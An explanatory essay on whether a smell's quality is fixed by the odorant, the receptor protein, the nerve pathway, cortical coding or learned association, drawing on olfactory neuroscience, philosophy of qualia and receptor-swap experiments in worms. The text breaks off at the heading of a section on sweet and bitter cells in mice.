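# What fixes the quality of a smell: the receptor, the nerve pathway or the brain's coding

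## The question and how the sense of smell works

Olfaction, the sense of smell, begins with nerve cells in the lining of the nose that respond to small airborne molecules. Molecules that have a smell are called odorants. In her Nobel lecture, *Unraveling the Sense of Smell*, Buck (2004) gave an estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 chemicals that humans can sense as distinct odours.

Smelling something is also an experience with a particular character. Coffee smells different from lavender, and someone who had never smelled either could not learn the difference from a chemical formula. Philosophers use "qualitative character", or "quality" for short, to mean what an experience is like for the person having it. *Odors as cognitive constructs* (Doty, 2025), a review of two thousand years of attempts to classify smells, quotes the Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley, who wrote that lavender-smell, clove-smell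 and garlic-smell are "names of states of consciousness, and have no existence except as such". This leaves open what in the nose or the brain determines which of these states a person is in.

### Five candidates

Suppose that tomorrow's coffee smells different from today's. The most ordinary explanation is that the beans have changed, and with them the mixture of odorants above the cup. But the same beans could also smell different. Odorants travel only as far as the lining of the nose, where they bind to receptor proteins on the sensory cells, and a change in those proteins might alter the smell. The cells could also keep their proteins while their fibres ran to a different place in the brain, so that coffee now excited a nerve pathway that something else used to excite. Every pathway could be intact and the pattern of activity in the cortex could still differ. Or the whole route could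 be unchanged and only the drinker's history be different, for example because coffee was all they drank during a week of seasickness.

That gives five candidates for what fixes the quality of a smell: the molecule, the receptor protein, the nerve line, the downstream pattern of activity, and what the person has learned to associate with that pattern. Learned association lies in the connections between brain cells and, unlike the others, is not a stage in the signal's path inward. It could alter both the pattern itself and what the pattern calls to mind.

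In ordinary life the five candidates change together. Coffee and tea give off different molecules, which excite different receptors and nerve pathways and produce different patterns in the cortex, so the difference in their smell favours none of the five. To separate the candidates, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others constant. If any two molecules that produced the same cortical activity also smelled alike, the molecule would matter only as a cause of that activity. Doty notes that some chemicals with different structures have the same odour. This counts against the view that quality can be determined directly from the molecule, but it leaves open which of the later stages fixes it.

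Strictly, "receptor identity" means only the protein that a sensory cell carries. Researchers often also use the term for the cell's channel, meaning its fibre and the place in the brain where the fibre ends. Protein and channel normally go together, so the loose usage does no harm, but it gives the claim that "the receptor fixes the quality" two possible meanings. It may mean that something about the protein itself, such as its shape or the way it binds, makes an odorant smell of coffee rather than lavender. Or it may mean that the protein only determines which odorants can excite a given channel, and that the channel's activity stands for the quality whatever sets it off. A channel of that kind is called a labelled line, an idea with roots in Müller's law, a nineteenth-century principle about nerves and sensations.

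### From the nose to the cortex

According to Doty, humans have nearly 400 types of smell receptor, spread over 6 to 10 million sensory cells. *Scientists create detailed map of odor receptors* (2026), a news summary from the US National Institutes of Health, gives about 500. Mice have more than 1,000. Human colour vision, by comparison, uses only three kinds of light-sensitive cell.

Each sensory cell in the nose carries one receptor type, with rare exceptions. Most of the evidence for this rule comes from mice, but it seems to hold in people too, starting well before birth. *A single-cell and spatial atlas of early human olfactory development* reports that most of the immature sensory cells with any receptor gene switched on had only one.

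Each sensory cell in the nose sends a fibre to the olfactory bulb, the first brain structure to receive the nose's signals. There the fibres of cells with the same receptor, which had been scattered among millions of others, come together in small knots of nerve endings called glomeruli. A mouse bulb has roughly 3,600 glomeruli, according to *Primary sensory map formations reflect unique needs and molecular cues*, and each receptor type typically supplies one on the inner side of the bulb and one on the outer side. Because of this convergence, the pattern of active glomeruli shows which receptor types an odorant has excited.

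Dorrego-Rivas and Grubb (2022), in *Developing and maintaining a nose-to-brain map of odorant identity*, describe how the nose replaces its sensory cells throughout adult life, and how each new cell must connect to the right glomerulus. Coffee still smells like coffee after the cells are replaced, so the quality of a smell must depend on something the new cells share with the old ones. This could be the receptor protein, the glomerulus they connect to, or both.

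The effects of the receptor protein and the fibre's destination are hard to separate, because the protein helps to determine the destination. According to Francia and Lodovichi (2021), in *The role of the odorant receptors*, the receptor sits both on the hair-like cilia in the nose, where it binds odorants, and at the far tip of the fibre, where it helps to steer growth. According to *Neural map formation in the mouse olfactory system*, a fibre's position from top to bottom of the bulb depends on where the cell sits in the nose. Only its position from front to back depends on the receptor, through the level of a signalling molecule (cyclic AMP) that the receptor generates. Giving a cell a new receptor gene may therefore also redirect its fibre, in which case the experiment changes two of the possible causes of a smell's quality at once.

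Each of the bulb's output cells takes its direct input from a single glomerulus, and local inhibitory cells adjust the balance between the output cells. The output cells project to several areas, the largest of which is the piriform cortex. Unlike signals from the eye and ear, their signals do not stop in the thalamus on the way to the cortex. In the piriform cortex, signals mix and the bulb's orderly layout disappears. The slides for Buck's lecture on the Nobel Prize (2018) website model cortical neurons as coincidence detectors, cells that fire when inputs from several receptor types arrive together.

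Those slides warrant some caution because they also present a fixed map of receptor inputs in the cortex, and Buck and her co-authors retracted the paper behind that map in 2008 after failing to reproduce it. Later tracing by other groups found no such map; fibres from a single glomerulus spread widely over the piriform cortex. The same line of work did support the convergence, showing that individual cortical cells receive input from several glomeruli.

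The piriform cortex sends signals to the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe above the eyes, both directly and through the thalamus. The orbitofrontal cortex also receives taste signals. Its activity often tracks how rewarding a smell is at that moment, so its response to a food odour falls once the animal or person has eaten their fill of that food. The smell may still be just as recognisable, which is one reason to distinguish quality from valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a stimulus is.

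### The combinatorial code

There are many thousands of odorants but only a few hundred receptor types, so each smell cannot have its own receptor. Bettina Malnic, working with Buck and others, exposed single sensory cells from mice to a series of related odorants, watched for the rise in calcium that marks a response, and identified the receptor gene used by each responding cell. They showed in 1999 that one receptor responded to several odorants, one odorant excited several receptors, and different odorants excited different combinations of receptors. The table illustrates this with invented odorants and receptors.

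| | Receptor 1 | Receptor 2 | Receptor 3 | Receptor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odorant A, weak | active | active | – | – |
| Odorant A, strong | active | active | active | – |
| Odorant B | – | active | active | – |
| Odorant C | – | – | active | active |

Receptor 2 is active for both A and B, so its activity alone cannot distinguish them, but the whole row can. In this combinatorial code, the full set of active receptor types represents the odour, rather than any single one. As the second row shows, a stronger dose of the same odorant also activates receptors that bind it less readily, so the row can change while the molecule stays the same. This may explain why some odorants change in quality with concentration.

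Such a code can represent a very large number of odors. If every odorant excited exactly three of 400 receptor types, there would be 400 × 399 × 398 / 6, or about 10.6 million, possible combinations. If any subset of the receptor types could be active, there would be 2⁴⁰⁰, a number with 121 digits. These figures are upper limits on what the receptors could distinguish, and people may notice only a small fraction of those differences.

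Real responses are also graded, and they do not simply add up. Doty stresses that one odorant in a mixture can block a receptor that another would have excited. The row for coffee is therefore not the sum of the rows for its ingredients. Most everyday smells are mixtures of dozens of chemicals. A person cannot pick these out of the mixture, and they may smell quite unlike the whole when sniffed separately.

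Malnic's experiment varied the odorant and measured neural activity in cells removed from the animal. It established how odorants map onto receptors, but it did not test whether the combination of receptors fixes the quality of a smell, because no mouse or human smelled anything. The contrast with labelled lines is also easy to overstate. Each glomerulus still belongs to one receptor type, so a combinatorial code is made of lines, though no single line represents coffee by itself. This leaves open whether the order in which glomeruli respond is part of the code.

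### A map of the receptors in the nose

Until recently, the layout of receptors in the nose seemed disordered compared with the rest of the system. According to *A map in the nose!* (2025), a post from Sandeep Robert Datta's lab at Harvard Medical School, the main model for about thirty years was that each maturing cell switched on one of about 1,000 receptor genes at random. Researchers recognised a few broad zones that limited which genes a cell could switch on. As late as 2021, *Topographic organization in the olfactory bulb* described the receptor cells as "almost randomly distributed".

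Two papers published in *Cell* on 28 April 2026 replaced that picture. In one, *A spatial code governs olfactory receptor choice and aligns sensory maps*, Brann, Tsukahara and colleagues (2026) combined single-cell sequencing, which shows which genes each cell has switched on, with methods that locate those genes in the tissue. The data covered around 5.5 million neurons from more than 300 mice, according to Live Science's *First-of-its-kind map of the mouse nose reveals surprises*. Each of the roughly 1,100 receptor types had its own average position between the top and bottom of the nasal lining. Together they form about a thousand overlapping bands, in essentially the same order in every mouse the team examined.

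This order comes from a gradient in the effect of retinoic acid, a relative of vitamin A, from the top to the bottom of the lining. Adding or removing retinoic acid shifted the whole receptor map up or down. As Brann and colleagues describe the mechanism, a cell's position sets a programme of gene activity that makes some receptor genes more likely to be chosen and includes the guidance molecules that direct the cell's fibre to the bulb. Position sets only the probability of each receptor, so neighbouring cells can end up with different ones, but it biases the choice much more finely than the old zones implied.

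The companion study, first released as a preprint, reached a similar result by imaging receptor RNA directly in tissue slices from 13 mice (Bintu, Isogai and colleagues, 2025, *Molecular and Spatial Organization of the Primary Olfactory System*). Receptor types formed overlapping rings that shifted continuously from the centre of the lining to its edge, with no sharp zone boundaries. A receptor's place in that sequence correlated at 0.97 with its height in the olfactory bulb. The bulb data came from only two animals, and the position of a given receptor's glomeruli matched between them to within about three glomerulus widths, so the alignment is tight for neighbourhoods of glomeruli but looser for single glomeruli.

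In a normal mouse, a cell's position, its receptor protein and the destination of its fibre all vary together, because one developmental programme influences all three. Observing normal mice therefore cannot show whether the protein or the nerve pathway matters to how something smells. The map is of receptors, and nobody has shown that neighbouring receptors on it stand for similar smells. Datta's group is still working out why the bands come in the order they do. Isaacs-Thomas (2026) notes in *Like Other Senses, Smell Receptors Map Onto Mouse Brain* that it is not yet known whether the human nose has the same arrangement.

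### What behaviour, report and recording can measure

Anatomy shows where a signal can go. To link the signal to a smell, researchers use animal behavior, people's reports and recordings of neural activity, but each of these misses part of what "quality" means.

The simplest animal test, which measures valence, is to present an odour and see whether the mouse approaches or backs away. A mouse may avoid fox scent and spoiled food in the same way even if the two smells are nothing like each other. In a discrimination test, the experimenter rewards a lick after odour A but not after odour B, and a mouse that learns the rule must be detecting some difference between them. Mice are very good at this and can tell apart many pairs of mirror-image molecules. But the difference they detect may not be one of quality. One odour may be stronger, or it may sting, because many odorants also excite the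 trigeminal nerve, which carries touch, cooling and irritation from the face.

A generalisation test is more informative. The mouse first learns to respond to odour A and then meets a new odour, C. If it treats C as if it were A, that is some evidence that the two seem alike to it. Enough such results yield a quality space, a map in which experiences lie closer together the more alike they seem. This is about as close as animal behaviour gets us to the quality of a smell. It shows how smells relate to one another, and we have to infer from those relations what any one of them is like for the mouse.

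People can describe what they smell, which makes human report the most direct measure of odour quality, but it is imprecise. Most odour words name a source, so someone who says "it smells of coffee" may be identifying the source more than describing the smell. Doty cites a 1985 atlas of odour profiles in which more than a hundred panellists could apply any of 146 descriptors to each sample. For vanillin, the main odorant of vanilla, 67 per cent used "vanilla", 66 per cent "sweet" and 48 per cent "chocolate". The third of the panel who did not choose "vanilla" may have had a different experience, or may have had the same one and described it differently, and the percentages do not show which. Language, culture and familiarity with the odour also affect the answers. Still, trained panels have given much the same profiles when tested again, so the reports are at least partly stable, and asking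 which of two odours is more like a third partly avoids the vocabulary problem.

Recordings can show which cells respond to an odour, in what combination and when, without relying on words or licking. Bintu and colleagues used a gene that active neurons switch on to see which receptor types responded to the scent of mouse pups. NIH reports that this scent activated more receptor types and more brain regions in mothers than in females that had never mated. The odour came from the same source but the animals were in different states, so something besides the choice of stimulus was shaping the response. Pups may smell different to a mother, or they may smell the same but stronger or more important. To decide between these possibilities, an experimenter would need a separate measure of how the pups smell to her, and the only one available in a mouse is behaviour.

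## The argument that quality is only coding and association

Pressure on a closed eye makes a person see a flash of colour. An electric current produces a sensation of light in the eye, sound in the ear and taste on the tongue. The German physiologist Johannes Müller concluded from facts like these that we directly perceive the activity of our own sensory nerves, not the outside thing that caused it. *Realism without tears I* (Isaac, 2019) traces this principle, the law of specific nerve energies, from an early version in 1826 to its best-known statement in 1840, in the physiology textbook that Müller had been publishing since 1833.

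### From the stimulus to the nerve

Müller's facts show that one cause produces different sensations in different sense organs, and that very different causes produce the same kind of sensation in one organ. A blow, an electric current and a beam of light have little in common physically, so the flash that all three produce when they act on the eye cannot be a copy of a property they share. The quality of the sensation must therefore come from somewhere in the nervous system, not from the stimulus.

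Müller supported the law with motor nerves, whose effects are visible. Isaac (2019) recounts in *Realism without tears II* that a frog's thigh muscle contracts whether the experimenter scrapes its nerve with a pin, shocks the nerve, holds a flame to it or pours alkali on it. Müller thought sensory nerves worked the same way in the other direction.

The twentieth-century psychologist James Gibson thought this gave far too much weight to unusual cases, since people seldom perceive things by being poked in the eye, and the "taste" of a battery may not be much like the taste of food. Isaac answers that a later stage of the brain receives only the signal, with no record of what caused it, so unusual stimuli are a fair way to find out what the nerve contributes. That seems right for a single fibre, but Gibson also held that perception responds to patterns across many fibres. This matters a good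 deal for smell, because its code is combinatorial.

The law distinguishes only between the senses. It explains why a current in the nose might produce a smell and not a sound, but not why coffee smells different from lavender. To explain that, we have to apply the law to the separate lines within one sense, which leads to the idea of labelled lines.

Müller also left open whether quality depends on a special property of each nerve or on the part of the brain where the nerve ends, and his followers disagreed about it. Ernst Mach and Ewald Hering held that the nerves of each sense must contain something physically distinctive, because otherwise nothing would explain why the senses feel different. Emil du Bois-Reymond, who discovered the electrical impulse in nerves, thought that all nervous activity was fundamentally electrical and assigned the qualities to regions of the brain. Hermann von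 Helmholtz held that a sensation gets its character from the role its nerve signal acquires through learned associations. The dispute between fixed lines and learned association is therefore about 150 years old.

### From the nerve to its connections

Physiology has since gone against Mach and Hering. Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, writes that every vertebrate sense begins with transduction, the conversion of one form of energy into another. Light, sound waves, heat, pressure and the binding of an odorant all become differences in electric charge across the membranes of nerve cells. After that, an impulse from the nose is the same sort of event as an impulse from the eye.

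The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that the brain performs no second transduction, meaning that it doesn't turn impulses back into an aroma. A disc player turns digits back into light and sound because someone is watching, but nobody sits inside the head. If the brain did produce an aroma, it would have to turn it into impulses again before the person could say "coffee". That leaves only the impulses, and as they are all alike, the difference between a smell and a sight has to come from which cells fire, what those cells connect to and how the rest of the brain uses their activity. For example, when someone turns their head, everything they see shifts in a predictable way, whereas a smell stays much the same.

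The whole argument then runs as follows.

1. The same stimulus can produce different qualities in different senses, and different stimuli can produce the same quality in one sense. (Empirical)
2. Nerve impulses are of one kind in all the senses, and no later stage of the brain turns them into anything else. (Empirical)
3. Two experiences cannot differ in quality unless something in the brain also differs. (Philosophical)
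4. So a difference in quality depends on which cells fire, in what pattern, and what they connect to. (From 1, 2 and 3)
5. All that matters about those cells is how their patterns of activity relate to one another and to the rest of the person's mental life. (Philosophical)
6. Learning sets these relations and can reset them. (Empirical)
7. So coding and association fix the quality of a smell. (From 4, 5 and 6)

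Premise 1 is secure. Premise 2 is true of the impulses, but the cells that carry them also differ in chemistry, shape and rhythm of firing. Step 4 assumes that none of these differences contributes to quality. A dualist, who thinks that the mind is something more than the brain, could deny premise 3. Most people who work on smell would not, and the disputes that matter here start after step 4.

Someone who believes in labelled lines can accept the earlier premises but rejects premise 5. On their view, quality depends only on which cells fire, so activity in a particular line is the smell of coffee, whatever that smell resembles and whatever the person associates with it. Thought experiments in which chips gradually replace neurons are aimed at the same premise. Someone else could accept premise 5 but reject premise 6, holding that relations fix quality but that development wires most of them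 in before birth. Premise 6 is a matter of degree, and only experiments can show how far learning can reset these relations.

### Quality spaces

Premise 5 is vague until someone specifies which relations count. The most exact answer comes from quality-space theory, on which a quality is nothing more than a position in a quality space, a map of how similar experiences seem.

Clark argues for this from colour. Orange lies between red and yellow, but no physical fact about light puts it there. Many different mixtures of wavelengths look orange, and they share no position between the mixtures that look red and those that look yellow. The map can even have a different shape from the physical series. The standard example, given in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024), is that wavelengths form a line but hues form a ring.

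The stimuli that occupy a given position also vary between people. If an experimenter asks for the green chip that is neither yellowish nor bluish, each person consistently picks the same chip, but the chip differs from person to person. People share the arrangement, in which such a green exists and has certain neighbours. Clark concludes that a definition of orange can only give its position, as a reddish yellow that is equally similar to red and yellow and more similar to either than to turquoise, without mentioning any stimulus.

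This sounds wrong to most people, because orange seems to be a simple quality with no reference to anything else. Clark compares it to the weight of a bag of groceries, which seems to belong to the bag but depends on the mass of the Earth and the distance to its centre. Clark also cites a perceptual experiment, published in 1948, in which Hans Wallach projected a disc of light onto a screen with a ring of light around it. Brightening the ring made the disc look darker, although the light from the disc had not changed. When observers adjusted one disc to match another, the two could look the same grey even when one reflected up to ten times as much light, as long as the ratio of light intensity between disc and ring was about the same for both.

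Wallach's result shows that a shade of grey depends on a relation between two lights, and that a quality can seem simple and self-contained even when its cause is a comparison. It does not establish the stronger claim Clark needs, that a shade consists in its relations to other shades.

Another of Clark's arguments applies more directly to smell. Short-wavelength cones respond best to light of about 430 nanometres and perhaps half as strongly to light of 480. Doubling the intensity of the 480 light makes the responses equal, so a single cone cannot distinguish a change of wavelength from a change of brightness. Only a comparison between differently tuned cells can do so. The same is true of odorant receptors, since a weak response may come from a little of an odorant that fits well or a lot of one that fits badly. From the first few connections onwards, the nervous system works with comparisons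 between cells' responses.

Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, describe how to build a quality space for smell. An experimenter changes the ratio of a mixture's ingredients in small steps until a person can just tell the new version from the old. Enough of these just-noticeable differences, in enough directions, give a map of everything that person can tell apart by smell. Young and colleagues infer that the person's perceptual states must differ in matching ways, because otherwise the person could not make the discriminations. On their theory, olfactory qualities are these differences between perceptual states.

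In 2014 they knew of no attempt to build this map, and every attempt to arrange odours by other methods had failed. They attributed this to the number of distinguishable odours. A rose gives off 275 odorants, and people can distinguish almost any two odorants and most of the mixtures tested. By their estimate, a map of 1,000 odorants and all their mixtures would need about ten dimensions, and one of 100,000 would need seventeen.

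Those figures are probably too low. They come from placing four odorants at the corners of a square, eight at the corners of a cube and so on, with mixtures on the lines between them. But the diagonals of a square cross, and two quite different mixtures would have to smell the same at the crossing point. Young and colleagues themselves say that nobody has found such a pair, so the lines must not cross.

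More recently, *Geometric organization of olfactory descriptor data in the Poincaré disk* (2026) places odour descriptions in hyperbolic space instead. The room available there grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which may suit a sense with so many distinct qualities. The study presents its two-dimensional disc as a way of displaying similarities, not as an estimate of how many dimensions smell has or as a map from molecules to experience.

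Quality-space theory also allows two smells to differ in quality without the person noticing, which matters for the coffee drinker. Young and colleagues discuss an experiment by Li and others on pairs of mirror-image odorants that people could not tell apart. Conditioning changed what people had learned about one odorant of a pair, while the molecules stayed the same. Afterwards, people's behaviour showed that they could discriminate the two, but they still reported that the two smelled identical. Young and colleagues respond that conditioning created a new difference in quality that people were not aware of. This is consistent, because they define qualities by discrimination, whether conscious or not. But a difference that nobody notices is not a difference in what the smell is like for the person smelling it, so in this case, at least, their "mental qualities" are not qualities in the ordinary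 sense.

### Odours without fixed objects

A map of qualities is most useful if each odour stays in one place on it, but Ann-Sophie Barwich, a philosopher of the senses, doubts that odours do. In philosophy, a perceptual object is something that perception picks out as a stable unit, as vision picks out a cup. *A Critique of Olfactory Objects* (Barwich, 2019) considers three criteria for such an object: perception represents its physical cause reliably, the object stays the same as conditions change, and it stands out from its background as a whole with parts. All three come from theories of vision, and Barwich argues that smell meets none of them in the required form.

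Coffee aroma, for example, contains several hundred chemicals, including indole, which smells overpoweringly of faeces on its own. In the aroma, this smell disappears and indole contributes to a new one. There is also no simple rule for predicting a molecule's smell from its structure. A change of a single carbon atom can alter the quality completely, and molecules of almost identical shape can smell quite different.

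Barwich sees this variability as how smell works, whereas philosophers have often treated it as noise or illusion around some correct perception. On Barwich's account, the job of smell is to detect and evaluate changes in the surrounding chemistry, and a fixed label for each source would be of limited use for that. Barwich and Smith (2022), in *From Molecules to Perception*, add that variation between people does not make smell merely subjective. One person may find ethyl citronellyl oxalate strong and musky while another finds it light, sweet and pear-like, and genetic differences in their receptors may well explain why.

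This variation strongly supports the numbered argument's claim that the molecule does not fix the quality. It supports premise 6 less than it may seem to, because chemistry and receptors explain why an odour varies with the mixture or with a person's genes, and learning need not be involved. The variation also means that a quality space for smell describes one person under one set of conditions. Clark treats colour the same way, counting eight terms in a colour match, including the observer, the lighting, the surround and the eye's state of adaptation.

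### Swapping two receptors

A simplified nose with three receptor types, A, B and C, makes the competing views easier to compare. Each sends its signals along its own line, and three odours excite them to different degrees:

X = (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), Y = (0.8, 0.3, 0.1), Z = (0.1, 0.2, 0.9).

The distance between two odours can be defined as the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each line. X and Y differ by 0.1 on two lines, so they are √0.02, or 0.14, apart. X and Z are 1.13 apart, and Y and Z are 1.07 apart. X and Y therefore smell alike, and Z smells different from both. Swapping the labels of the first and third lines changes none of these distances, because the same squares are added in a different order.

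Now suppose that a geneticist swaps receptors A and C in the nose and leaves the wiring alone. The cells that carried A carry C, the cells that carried C carry A, and every fibre still ends where it did. (Geneticists can do something like this in mice, though the new receptor may also redirect the fibre.)

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X before the swap | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Y before the swap | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
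| Z before the swap | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| X after the swap | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Y after the swap | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Z after the swap | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

X now produces exactly the pattern that Z used to produce. The molecule and the protein that binds it are unchanged, so if either fixed the quality, X would smell as it always had. If quality depends on the pathway, X will at first smell like Z, and someone who knew X as coffee and Z as lavender would smell lavender in a cup of coffee.

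The pathway views disagree about how X will smell after the person has gone on drinking coffee for some months. By then the pattern (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) is associated with breakfast, warmth, bitterness and the word "coffee", and no longer with soap and linen. On the association view, those associations made the old pattern the smell of coffee, so X smells like X again once the new pattern has them all. On the fixed-line view, X still smells like Z, and the person has learned to call that smell "coffee" and to enjoy it in the morning.

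It is hard to think of a test that would decide between the two views, because both predict the same names, behaviour and similarity judgements. The swap left every distance unchanged, so Y is still 0.14 from X. The views differ only on whether X smells the same now as it did before the operation, and the person has to judge that from memory.

Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, used almost the same case to argue that memory cannot settle it. ("Qualia" means qualities of experience.) He imagines a coffee taster, Mr Chase, whose taste connections a surgeon has swapped, so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. Chase adapts until every test of behaviour and speech gives the same results as before. Suppose physiologists then find that the adaptation happened in the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. The tastes may still be abnormal, and Chase may fail to notice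 because his standard of comparison has shifted too. Or the comparison may take place before the taste becomes conscious, and its adjustment may have restored the old tastes. The finding fits both explanations, and Chase cannot tell by introspection which is true.

Another example in the same essay, this time without surgery, involves Chase and his colleague Sanborn, who have both stopped enjoying the coffee whose taste they are paid to keep constant. Chase says that it tastes the same but that his palate has become more educated and no longer likes it. Sanborn says that it tastes different now and that he would still enjoy the old taste. Blind tastings could make one account more plausible than the other. If Chase cannot recognise a coffee a few minutes after the first sip, there is little reason to trust his claim to remember its taste from six years ago. But it would still be impossible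 to tell a small shift in how the coffee tastes to him from a small shift in his standards.

Dennett concludes that the idea of a taste apart from all of a person's reactions to it makes no sense, so there is no further fact for the two sides to disagree about. He does not conclude that the association view is right. One can reject his conclusion and still accept that neither physiology nor introspection can distinguish between the two hypotheses in an imagined case. This difficulty is a good reason to be modest about which hypothesis is true, but it does not show that they are the same hypothesis.

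### Inverted qualities and lopsided spaces

The main objection to the argument is that similarities and associations may not determine quality. In its oldest form, from John Locke, two people use colour words in the same way, but grass looks to one the way a tomato looks to the other. Every similarity and association is the same for both, but the qualities differ. If that is possible, relations do not fix quality and premise 5 is false. The three-receptor nose provides an olfactory version. Suppose one person has had the swapped wiring since birth and another has the normal wiring. The distances between odours are the same for both, and a lifetime of smelling coffee gives them the same associations with it. On the fixed-line view, coffee still smells to each the way lavender smells to the other.

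Defenders of quality spaces reply that an undetectable inversion needs a symmetrical space, and that real quality spaces are asymmetrical. Clark lists asymmetries in human colour. The deepest red is further from white than the deepest yellow is, people discriminate wavelengths more finely in some parts of the spectrum than in others, and at dawn red and green become visible before yellow and blue. Someone with inverted colours would find the wrong pairs easy to tell apart, so others could detect the inversion.

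The example shows how this would work for smell. The calculation above treated the three lines equally. Suppose instead that the brain is more sensitive to line 1, so that a difference there counts double. Before the swap, X and Y differ by 0.1 on line 1, counted as 0.2, and by 0.1 on line 2, so they are 0.22 apart. After the swap, they differ on lines 2 and 3 and are only 0.14 apart. The person then finds X and Y harder to tell apart than before, and an experimenter can measure that without asking them to remember anything.

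Unequal weights also allow quality-space theory to be applied to relearning. If practice restores all the old distances, including the one between X and Y, then X is back in its old position on the map and, on this theory, smells as it used to. If the distances stay as the swap left them, X is still near Z's old position, whatever the person calls it. The symmetrical version provides no basis for deciding between these outcomes. Unlike the association view, Clark's account defines a quality by its similarities to other qualities, so for Clark a quality could keep its position while all its causes and effects changed. Quality-space theory therefore supports the coding half of the argument more than the association half.

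This reply depends on the quality space of smell being asymmetric, which nobody has measured. Young and colleagues expect it to be, because every quality space that researchers have worked out in enough detail is asymmetric. Even so, asymmetry would rule out only inversions that rearrange one set of qualities. A person's smells could still all be unlike anyone else's but stand in the same asymmetric pattern. Clark grants that inversion is conceivable and argues only that people would detect it.

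### The view that qualities are intrinsic

Many philosophers think that relations between smells don't explain their quality. *Structure & Quality* (2025) defines structure as whatever an abstract description, such as an equation, can capture completely, and quality as the intrinsic, ineffable properties that we know through experience. By these definitions, a complete map of odour similarities would fully describe their structure, but someone who had never smelled anything could memorise it and still not know what coffee smells like.

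A good argument for this view starts from the similarities between smells. Coffee smells more like toast than like lavender, and the natural explanation is that each has a smell of its own and that two of these are alike. Clark quotes a version from Paul Boghossian and David Velleman, who argue that people have no basis for assigning a colour a position in a space unless they already see it as one. Clark answers that a patch can have a position without looking as if it has one, and that an experimenter can work out the position from what the person can tell apart. That explains how an experimenter finds the position, but it leaves open whether the position makes the quality what it is or the quality determines the position.

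Clark replies that if qualities were intrinsic, their resemblances would be accidental. Orange could then have resembled blue more than red, which seems absurd. But resemblances can follow from intrinsic properties. A ten-centimetre stick is closer in length to an eleven-centimetre stick than to a metre rule, and this could not have been otherwise while all three kept their lengths. The resemblances between smells might likewise follow from their intrinsic qualities.

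Clark's best case also does not carry over easily to smell. The philosopher Joseph Levine suggested that someone might see only one hue, and see it just as others do. Clark replies that this cannot happen, because the visual system registers red and green as opposite ends of a single scale, so nobody could have one without the other. No such opposed pairs are known in smell. A person with a single working type of odorant receptor might therefore experience only one smell and have nothing to compare it with, and a purely relational theory explains very little about what that smell would be like.

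A more technical difficulty goes back to the mathematician Max Newman, who pointed out in 1928 that, given enough items of any kind, someone can always define relations among them that form a required pattern. If a quality is only a position in a pattern, almost anything could count as having it. Quality-space theorists can answer that only real similarities count, not invented ones, but they must then explain what makes a similarity real.

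*Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) raises this objection on behalf of integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects that a system has for itself. The theory is a middle position on which quality is structure, but structure inside each experience rather than in its relations to other experiences. On this view, even a quality that seems simple, such as red, has an internal structure that introspection cannot reach. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) applies the theory's method to the experience of space, time and objects. The method is to describe the parts of an experience and how they fit together, then look for causal relations in the brain with the same form.

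Someone can hold that quality is intrinsic without accepting fixed lines. Months of drinking coffee after a receptor swap would strengthen some connections in the brain and weaken others, which could change both what X calls to mind and the causal structure behind its present smell. To predict whether X ends up smelling like coffee, like lavender or like neither, an integrated information theorist would have to work out that structure before the swap and after the relearning, then compare the two.

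## Experiments that move receptors into different cells

Experiments like the imagined swap of receptors A and C have been done. Geneticists can make a sensory cell carry a receptor that normally belongs to another kind of cell, or they can leave the receptors alone and connect the cell to the wrong nerve fibre. Both procedures separate a receptor from its usual nerve pathway. Researchers can then test whether the animal still responds to a chemical as it always has or starts to respond as it does to the things that normally excite the new pathway.

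Because a new odorant receptor may also redirect the fibre in a mouse's nose, the clearest experiments come from worms, tongues and skin.

### A worm that flees an odour it normally seeks

The soil worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and different ones drive approach and avoidance. A pair called AWA responds to attractive odorants such as diacetyl, which smells of butter to people. AWA detects diacetyl with a receptor called ODR-10. Another pair, AWB, responds to the repellent 2-nonanone. In 1997 Emily Troemel, Bruce Kimmel and Cornelia Bargmann moved ODR-10 from AWA to AWB. Troemel's doctoral thesis, *Chemosensory receptors in Caenorhabditis elegans* (1999), also describes this work.

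They began with mutant worms that had no working ODR-10 and neither approached nor avoided weak diacetyl. To these they added a copy of the gene with a control sequence that switched it on almost only in AWB. They then put the worms in the middle of a square plate with diacetyl near one edge, waited an hour and calculated a score:

(worms in the two strips nearest the odour − worms in the two strips farthest from it) ÷ all worms on the plate.

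A positive score means attraction. Normal worms scored above zero and the engineered worms scored below it, so the engineered worms were avoiding an odour that worms normally seek. Eight separately made strains gave similar results.

Killing the AWB neurons with a laser abolished the avoidance, confirming that the signal came through AWB and not through stray receptors in other cells. Worms with extra copies of the gene under its usual control sequence were still attracted to diacetyl, so excess receptor alone did not cause the avoidance. Worms with ODR-10 in both AWA and AWB did not respond to diacetyl, as if attraction and avoidance had cancelled out. Disabling an ion channel that AWA needs for this signal but AWB does not made these worms avoid diacetyl, while disabling one that only AWB needs restored some of the attraction.

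The experiment varied which neuron carried the receptor while keeping the molecule, the receptor protein and the worms' upbringing the same. The worms' behaviour depended on the neuron. ODR-10 does not seem to steer the worm's nerve fibres as odorant receptors do in mice, so a change in wiring is unlikely to explain the result. Unaltered worms also show both responses, approaching weak diacetyl through AWA and avoiding concentrated diacetyl through a different neuron, ASH, according to *Chemosensory signal transduction in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Ferkey, Sengupta and L'Etoile, 2021).

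But worms must rely on more than which neuron is active. AWA detects both diacetyl and pyrazine, and worms can tell the two apart, which they could not do from AWA's overall activity alone. The neuron seems to determine whether the worm approaches, while something inside it, probably connected with the receptor, helps to distinguish one attractive odour from another. The direction of movement can also change. Rockefeller University's *By recognizing odors, a single neuron controls reactions* describes later work from Bargmann's laboratory in which one sensory neuron could direct worms either towards an odour or away from it, depending on conditions inside and outside the animal.

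### Sweet and bitter cells in mice

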